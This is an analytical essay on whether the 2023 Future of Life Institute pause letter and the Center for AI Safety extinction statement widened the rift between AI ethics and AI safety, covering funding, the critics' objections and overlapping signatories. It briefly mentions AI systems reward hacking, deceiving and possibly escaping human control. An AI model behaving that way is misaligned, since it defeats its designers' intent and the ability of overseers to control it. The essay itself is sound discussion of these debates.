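# Did the 2023 AI extinction-risk letters deepen the divide between AI ethics and AI safety?

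## The two letters and the two research communities

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy concerned with the damage AI can do. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use, while those in AI safety work on keeping increasingly capable systems under control and preventing catastrophe. In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each published an open letter warning about advanced AI. Prominent AI ethics researchers publicly objected, and many commentators have since written of a rift between the fields. Whether the letters widened that rift depends on how far apart the fields already were and on what counts as widening it.

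### What each field studies, and who pays for it

The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, attributes the difference mostly to emphasis. AI ethics researchers concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost privacy and the carbon footprint of training. Safety researchers concentrate on what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control. They worry mainly about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Häggström works in both fields but places himself nearer to safety.

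The two fields also have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. Later researchers turned those worries into engineering problems such as "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective served and what history of unequal treatment the training data reflected.

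Even the names of the two communities are in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition of AI safety, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under that definition, most of AI ethics would be AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the definition appealing, but argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

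AI ethics has two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both founded in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from their proceedings with 1,780 safety papers. It found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so it drew the safety papers from an earlier survey, individual researchers, and 35 laboratories and other groups. It left out blog posts, although safety researchers often discuss their newest work on blogs such as LessWrong. The most common concerns were discrimination and exclusion in the ethics papers, and systems that their designers had specified or tested badly in the safety papers. The venues overlap somewhat, since researchers from both fields also publish at the large general machine learning conferences.

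Much of the money for AI safety has come from technology fortunes. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) named Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the donors. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $80 million for research on risks from advanced AI, according to *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, an essay on the site of GISME, a Georgetown University institute. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

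Comparable totals for AI ethics are harder to find, and grants to one field alone cannot show whether funding is imbalanced. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report a complaint among ethics researchers that existential risk draws away funding and talent, though some people on the safety side deny any such imbalance.

### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It proposed that the labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

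According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The other signatories did not help draft it. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, co-signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Musk also signed, but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor noted that week.

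By 31 March the Future of Life Institute said that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and by August 2026 the letter's page showed 31,810 signatures. The total is approximate because someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people added the names of others who had never signed. The institute said that it then improved its checks, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list.

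Extinction was only one of the letter's subjects. The Future of Life Institute asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and job loss are ordinary subjects in AI ethics, as are several of the institute's proposed remedies, such as independent auditing, the labelling of synthetic media and legal liability for harm. The letter's first footnote cites both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper about the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other listed authors. These four soon published a statement against the letter.

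The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not request a pause, a law or any other specific action by labs or governments. The Center explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted a short text to make this easier.

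Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were at the top of the list. Three heads of leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of release.

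Extinction is the only danger from AI mentioned in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. The Center did address present harms elsewhere. In the press release, it called it crucial to address the damage that people around the world already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of misuse and misinformation. People who read only the statement would not have seen these remarks.

The two texts differ in their requests, the dangers they cover and their backers, so treating "the letters" as one event with one effect would be a mistake. The pause letter is harder to fit into a simple account of the quarrel. Its drafters included present harms and cited one of the best-known papers in AI ethics, yet Bristow and colleagues recount that researchers still objected that it gave speculative risks too much weight. Leaving out present harms therefore cannot fully explain their anger.

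### A quarrel older than 2023

In October 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had just helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already deployed (Crawford and Calo 2016). Their examples came from hospitals and from courtrooms, where judges were using software to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Crawford and Calo complained that thought experiments about superintelligent machines and self-driving cars dominated public debate instead. The claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, known here as the distraction hypothesis, was therefore in print more than six years before the pause letter.

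Others soon described two groups as well as two subjects. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, wrote of "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and argued that the apparent gap was a mistake. They pointed out that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape the long-term outcome, and that people working on today's problems could use long-term researchers' forecasting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later signed the pause letter, according to *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

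By 2022 the tone was sharper. In a Vox article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), Kelsey Piper described two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Piper quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that some people in long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. That November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström repeats the remark and thinks it is overstated but truer than one might wish.

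These impressions from people close to the quarrel are enough to rule out the idea that the letters created it. They do not show how common the hostility was in 2022, the figure needed for comparison with 2023. Bender rejects even the word "schism" as ahistorical, in a post that OODA Loop republished. The word suggests a single community that later split, and the separate origins of the two fields give little support to that picture.

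The institutions were separate too. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It examines how members build and maintain this community through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student could join a university reading group, take advice from a career service with ties to effective altruism, get a job at an AI company and discuss research on the community's own forums without needing to meet anyone from AI ethics.

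The study came out after the letters, but Ahmed and colleagues date the community's growth from the early 2000s and describe a large amount of funding in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. This history makes it hard to attribute a gap in collaboration after 2023 to the letters. People who train and publish in different places and answer to different funders seldom write papers together, so one would expect such a gap even if nobody had written either letter.

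### Two camps as a caricature

Bristow and colleagues accept that the tension is real but object to the picture of two opposing camps. In the stereotypes, ethics people care only about social harms, see the roots of the problem as social and dismiss recent progress in AI as hype, while safety people care only about extinction, see a technical problem and believe the hype. Bristow and colleagues find that people disagree about how soon AI will do most economically useful work, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and how dangerous openly released models are, and that many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. There are also more than two groups, including security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and "accelerationists" who want faster development.

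They do find that many of the disagreements stem from a more basic one about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. People in safety generally expect that continued progress will eventually produce systems that could escape it. People in ethics generally consider the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has reason to regard money spent on it as wasted, and perhaps to doubt the motives of those who ask for more.

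The labels mislead in other ways. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is not a safety issue for the person arrested. "Ethics" is also misleading, since longtermism is itself an ethical position. Yet Bristow and colleagues keep using labels for the two stereotypes, because people in public debates think and argue in those terms. The conferences, forums and funders described above are also real, and nobody can measure whether two communities have moved apart without a rule for distinguishing them, though any such rule must specify how to treat the people in between.

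Their essay is weaker evidence about the conflict's consequences. They write that the perceived conflict affects how much people working on AI can trust each other and collaborate. Their source for this is one of several they withhold to protect individuals, which is understandable but means readers cannot check the claim. They also think traditional and social media exaggerate the conflict, which is a reason not to judge its size by the most quotable exchanges.

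### What "deepen" could mean

The claim that the letters deepened the divide might mean that public argument became more hostile. The evidence for that is in statements, interviews and social media posts, which are hard to sample fairly because insults spread further than polite disagreement.

A deeper divide might instead mean that people from the two fields did less work together, which could be measured by counting co-authored papers, joint appeals and shared organisations. Many of the papers that appeared in 2023 came from collaborations that began before either letter, so an effect could take a year or more to show. Joint work could also continue despite hostile public argument, since a few well-known people can trade insults while their less famous colleagues go on writing papers together.

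The critics usually made a different charge, that attention or money was moving from present harms to existential risk. Häggström sets out the logic using two neighbouring fields, here safety and ethics, and their union. If the fields do not overlap, the change in ethics' resources equals the change in the combined total minus the change in safety's resources. If the total is fixed, ethics loses every dollar or headline that safety gains. But if alarm about extinction makes people take all of AI's dangers more seriously, the total grows, and ethics can gain resources even while its share shrinks. Evidence of which happened would come from news coverage, grants, legislation and surveys of public concern.

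On any of these readings, showing that the letters caused a change requires a before-and-after comparison. A gap measured in 2025 could have been just as wide in 2021. Even a clear change in the spring of 2023 could have several possible causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in the same month as the pause letter, and both products gave people new reasons to argue about AI. Häggström warns that such confounders prevent strong conclusions from trends in that year. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about extinction risk or about something else. These experiments show how readers' concerns respond, which is relevant to public attention but hardly at all to whether two groups of researchers still work together.

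## What the critics objected to and how the letters' defenders replied

The pause letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, and on 31 March 2023 the paper's four listed authors replied. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published their response on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The Future of Life Institute published its answers to critics the same day. The argument that followed was about priorities, hype, the power of AI companies and the ideology behind the letters. Some of these objections have held up much better than others, and some leave far more room for the two fields to work together.

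### Which harms should come first

The four authors agreed with "a number of recommendations" in the pause letter, including systems for tracing and watermarking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary on DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

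The Future of Life Institute replied that it was not ignoring discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power or environmental damage. It called them deeply concerning and described present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also pointed to its past support for the EU AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Its *Policymaking In The Pause* combined the letter's calls for auditing, liability and labelling with controls on access to computing power and more money for technical safety research.

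So the two sides agreed on a fair amount of policy, some of it word for word. But this agreement does not answer Mitchell's complaint, which was about how the dangers were ranked. Two groups can support the same liability law and still disagree about which danger should get the headlines and which regulators should address first.

The Center for AI Safety went further to accommodate its critics. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and "also be reckless to ignore them". The Center's one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* backed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that had criticised the pause letter. One would stop developers of general-purpose AI from using a legal disclaimer to pass all the risk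 to their customers. The other would have regulators examine how companies build their models as well as how customers use them. The Center reasoned that scrutiny of training data could reduce bias and also catch systems that learn the wrong goal. A one-page endorsement takes little effort, though, and is weak evidence of where an organisation puts its staff and money.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral researchers who had helped word the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the overlap exists because present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. Their example is a health care algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending as a proxy. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.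 Another cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly with little accountability, as when the Dutch tax authority used risk profiles that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud.

This is a good argument for auditing and for human oversight of important decisions. It applies less well to low pay for data workers or the electricity used in training, which would remain problems even if every system did exactly what its designers wanted. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

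Other critics denied that extinction from AI belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They did not call the danger impossible, but argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier, and that other risks were as important and "much more urgent".

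In *Big bang, low bar*, Huw Price (2024), a philosopher who co-founded CSER, gives the main reply to people who would set extinction aside altogether. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Airlines have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of human extinction. Leading AI researchers put the risk far higher, so he considers the editorial close to reckless. Price's rule is a strong reason to keep extinction on the agenda, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget between an uncertain catastrophe and a wrongful accusation that has already been made. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan could accept it without changing their minds about urgency.

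Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the distraction hypothesis its most careful treatment in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate messages about the future, and laws aimed at future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. They find most of these links unsupported. For instance, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They grant that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

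Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral. Swoboda and colleagues cite growing or steady interest in AI ethics as evidence against distraction, and they attribute the surge in AI investment to ChatGPT rather than to warnings of extinction. But ChatGPT must have drawn attention to bias and misinformation too, so the evidence from growing interest in AI ethics has the confounding problem that Häggström warns about.

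### Hype, and who answers for a machine

The Stochastic Parrots response also objected to the pause letter's language. In the passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, it argues that talk of a "flourishing" or "potentially catastrophic" future exaggerates what automated systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. As a result, it argues, users trust ChatGPT too readily and blame shifts from the company to the machine. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", it says. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

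Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, developed the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "boosters" who promise abundance and "doomers" who warn of extinction both assume the technology is immensely powerful and more or less certain to arrive. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is impressive.

The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that AI systems were already "human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" and that no law of nature prevented further progress. It admitted it might be wrong about how soon general AI would arrive.

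The Future of Life Institute has turned out to be much closer to the truth about AI capability than its critics. The 2023 Stochastic Parrots statement described the risks of "imagined" digital minds with "human-competitive intelligence". By late 2026, AI systems solve open problems in mathematics and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Opponents of the extinction argument can no longer rest their case on the weakness of the technology. These capabilities do not settle whether the systems are conscious or will escape human control, but those questions are separate from whether the technology was oversold.

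The argument for accountability holds however capable AI is. A company that sells a system that can screen job applicants or move money should answer for the results, and a more capable system can do more damage before anyone notices. The argument is also compatible with AI safety, since the organisers of both letters wanted legal liability too. The remaining disagreement is mostly over vocabulary. Safety researchers say that a model "wants" or "deceives" because such words help them predict what it will do. Bender and Hanna worry that a company's lawyers will use the same language to shift responsibility from the company to the model.

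A related criticism has also held up. Deborah Raji, known for auditing commercial AI systems, argued with three co-authors at FAccT in 2022 that policy debates too often assume deployed AI works, when many systems fail at the task their sellers advertise. Although the best models of 2026 can find mathematical proofs, a welfare office may still buy a cheap risk-scoring tool that does not work, and the better models do not help the people it flags.

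### Hinton, Whittaker and the power of the companies

One bitter exchange that spring concerned Geoffrey Hinton's remarks about earlier AI whistleblowers rather than either letter. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and on 2 May CNN's Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised people, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. According to CNN's transcript (2023), Hinton answered that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving the company. He added that the whistleblowers' concerns "aren't as existentially serious as the idea of these things" becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

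Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, organised Google staff against a military contract before leaving the company in 2019. She told Fast Company that it was "stunning that someone would say" that harms already affecting Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers "aren't existential". She took Hinton's answer to mean "Those aren't existential to me."

Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to the whole species, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the existence of particular people. He had ranked the harms without denying them, and three days later, in PBS NewsHour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023), he named bias and discrimination among the risks that other people were already discussing. Agreeing on the word would not have ended the dispute, because Whittaker also complained that she "didn't see any solidarity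 or any action" from Hinton when less senior colleagues were risking their jobs. Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that she too was upset by his silence after Gebru's departure.

On 8 May, sixteen women and nonbinary experts, including Gebru, published a letter about the news media's reliance on wealthy white men to explain AI. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) quotes them as calling Hinton's remarks "but the latest in a long, global history" of ignoring such warnings.

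The anger came from an interview and from what had happened at Google between 2017 and 2020, not from the letters. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, and he told Tapper that if Americans stopped work on AI, people in China would not. The extinction statement was still four weeks away. When Hinton's name later appeared at the top of that statement, some readers in AI ethics were probably still angry.

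Hinton also told Tapper that the technology companies were "most likely to be able to see how to keep this under control". For Whittaker, those companies' power was the central issue. She argued that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the fact that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, made a similar objection to the pause letter. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, she said that the letter overlooked the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft and the threat to creative workers' jobs, and that it "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan added that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were the people best placed to use AI to gather power and wealth.

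People with opposite aims made the same argument about the companies' motives. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could "form a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023). He wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Suspicion of the companies' motives therefore does not show whether a person belongs to AI ethics or AI safety.

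The charge that the letters were an industry ploy fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The heads of several AI companies signed the extinction statement, a single sentence that required nothing of them. The pause letter asked the leading labs to stop their most valuable work, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign it. However, Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

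Brauner and Chan reply that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Swoboda and colleagues add that companies under scrutiny usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy firms did, and that technology executives would dominate policy debates anyway because they are rich and powerful. Both replies weaken the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products, but they do less to answer the milder claim that companies can profit from other people's sincere warnings. Whether companies profit depends on the rules that follow. A licensing scheme that only the largest companies can afford would help those companies, while strict liability probably would not.

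### The charge of ideology

Timnit Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors wrote that they were "not surprised" to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization". They associated the Future of Life Institute with a future in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people. This charge also predated the letters, as Gebru had attacked effective altruism's influence on AI safety in a November 2022 essay for *WIRED*.

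Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this criticism most fully in *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the same ideas drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can, whether adherents expect it to bring paradise or fear it will cause extinction. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue containing the paper and contend that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish.

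Critics of the acronym object to grouping the seven movements together. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the idea to a conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay, and the writer Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the acronym lumps together people with very different views. The pause letter fits poorly with Gebru and Torres's account, because an organisation they place among the promoters of AGI was asking the labs to pause. Hinton also fits it poorly. He described himself to Tapper as "just a scientist who suddenly realized" that AI systems were overtaking people, which is not how a long-standing adherent of any of the seven movements would describe themselves.

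The funding links between AI safety and effective altruism are a fair reason to ask who chose the field's research questions, but they are not evidence of whether advanced AI is dangerous. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They say nobody can properly test a system intended to do everything, so developers should build systems for defined tasks. Many safety researchers would at least agree that such a system cannot be properly tested.

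This objection probably damages relations between the fields more than any other. People who disagree about priorities can still campaign together for watermarking, but it is much harder to write a paper with someone who traces your intellectual tradition to eugenics, or with someone whose tradition you believe has those roots.

### Positions in between

In July 2023 Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the field's mostly technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could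 limit both current and potential dangers. Such an approach studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it, since a laboratory test of a model cannot show how overworked hospital staff will use it.

Lazar, who had called the extinction statement's priorities wrong only weeks earlier, wanted people with other training to help shape AI safety and did not conclude that the field was a mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later drew a similar practical lesson from their broad definition of safety. They argued that each effort to reduce harm should be judged on its merits, without "drawing arbitrary distinctions" between bias or privacy and the field's traditional subjects.

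In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objected to widening the field, calling it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put the survival of civilisation under the same heading as diversity in generated pictures. These are different problems, and a single budget line called "safety" could hide which one gets the money. Lazar and Nelson's argument still holds, because it is about the methods that both problems need.

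A person could doubt the technology and still support the pause letter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics of large language models, signed it. In an essay that same week, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that in the short term he was less worried about superintelligence than about unreliable systems being used very widely.

These exchanges involve the same few people. Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker appear often, partly because reporters knew they would give sharp quotes. Popular Science noted that DAIR recirculated its March statement in answer to the extinction statement in May, so anyone counting hostile responses would count the same text twice. Four people signed the DAIR statement and sixteen signed the letter about Hinton, which are small numbers for a field whose two main conferences have published well over a thousand papers. A larger group from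 one of them, the FAccT conference, also issued a statement, but ethics researchers who made no public comment may have agreed with Gebru, sided with Hinton or simply preferred to spend their time on research.

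## Who signed, who objected and who later worked together

A few well-known people did most of the arguing in the press, but thousands of others signed the letters. Their reasons for signing, and the names that appear on more than one list, are useful for checking whether AI ethics and AI safety were two hostile camps.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In spring 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 replies and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publishing the letter, so the sample came largely from the experts whose names gave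 it credibility.

Hardly any of these signatories added their names in the hope of an actual pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

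They all signed because they thought companies were developing AI too fast and wanted to object in public. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he did not think a thousand signatures alone would change anything. Others hoped to alert the public.

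Most respondents did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one put it. They worried about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Some raised the treatment of the workers who label training data, or the environmental impact of large models. The critics worked on many of the same issues.

The interviews show that some people signed the pause letter without being longtermists or expecting extinction, but not how common this was among all signatories. About three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted did not take part, and the two admit to "unabashed sampling bias". The interviews also took place after critics had attacked the letter as apocalyptic, which gave signatories some reason to stress other worries. Interviewees also approved how the paper represented them.

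The Center for AI Safety lists four of the named interview participants, Vardi, Phillip Isola, Benjamin Rosman and Alessandro Saffiotti, as signatories of the extinction statement, so the interviews don't amount to a rejection of extinction risk. Vardi signed that one-sentence statement even though he objected to nearly every line of the long letter.

All this weakens the charge of ideology against the signatories, but not against the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter.

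### The FAccT statement and the names in common

The executive committee of the FAccT conference issued its statement in 2023, and more than 250 people signed it. The signatories welcomed calls to develop AI in ways that protect "public interests and fundamental rights". They pointed to inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people health care, and to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They said their research had long anticipated harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and had already produced tools to audit and resist such systems. They asked policymakers to use those tools.

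Gebru, Deborah Raji, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan signed, as did Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her research on bias in facial analysis. Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who are known for their work on catastrophic risk, also signed.

Others also signed on both sides of the supposed divide. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reproduces about 1,340 early entries from the pause letter. At least sixteen of those people also signed the FAccT statement, and ten people on the FAccT list signed the extinction statement. Five signed all three texts, so these counts cover 21 people, roughly one in twelve of the FAccT signatories.

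| Which letter they signed | People who also signed the FAccT statement |
|---|---|
| Pause letter | Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Juan Pablo Bermúdez, Nick Brown, Alan Chan, Daniel Estrada, Aidan Kierans, Seth Lazar, Subho Majumdar, Albert Sabater, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, Nicholas Vincent |
| Extinction statement | Brian Christian, Andrew Critch, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Nicolas Moës |
| Both letters | Vincent Conitzer, Zachary Kenton, David Krueger, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Roman Yampolskiy |

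These counts are minimums, because the pause letter later collected more than twenty times as many signatures as the early list contains. Some early names on the letter were false, so a match does not prove that the person signed. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) independently named Lazar among the philosophers who had signed.

Lazar is the hardest person to place in either camp. He signed the pause letter and belonged to the five-person committee that issued the FAccT statement, yet he publicly opposed the extinction statement. Baeza-Yates is hard to place for a different reason. He signed both the FAccT statement and the pause letter, but rejected the pause letter's reasoning. A signature is evidence that someone was willing to appear beside the other names, but it is much weaker evidence of what they believe.

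That caution applies especially to the FAccT text, which never mentions extinction, a pause or either of the letters. Researchers could sign it whether they expected AI to kill everyone or thought the idea absurd. People outside the field could also sign, and several artists and illustrators did. Gebru and Yampolskiy both wanted policymakers to act on harms such as bias and misinformation, but their signatures do not show that they agreed about existential risk.

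Signatures also crossed the divide mostly in one direction. Several people who work on catastrophic risk signed the ethics community's FAccT statement, but Gebru, Raji, Buolamwini, Nelson and Narayanan are missing from both the early list of pause letter signatories and the Center for AI Safety's list. This is what one would expect from the texts, since safety researchers could sign the FAccT statement while conceding very little. Few of them deny that biased medical algorithms do harm, whereas many ethics researchers deny that extinction from AI should be ranked with nuclear war as a risk.

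Absence from a list is even harder to interpret. Four people wrote the Stochastic Parrots response, but only Gebru signed the FAccT statement. Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell did not sign, though they presumably had no objection to a call to protect people from biased algorithms. They may have been busy, disliked the wording or never seen the form.

FAccT is only one part of AI ethics, and some people from other parts of the field signed the letters. The pause letter's early signatories included Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and Jeroen van den Hoven, founding editor of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president in charge of its centre for responsible AI, signed the extinction statement, as did the AI ethics lead for Google Photos. Critics who distrust the companies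 might not count Google's staff as colleagues. But Ruttkamp-Bloem and van den Hoven are academics with long careers in the ethics of technology, so "AI ethics" as a whole did not oppose the letters.

Häggström, Huw Price and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who have since written about how the two kinds of concern relate, signed both letters. They were not neutral observers, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

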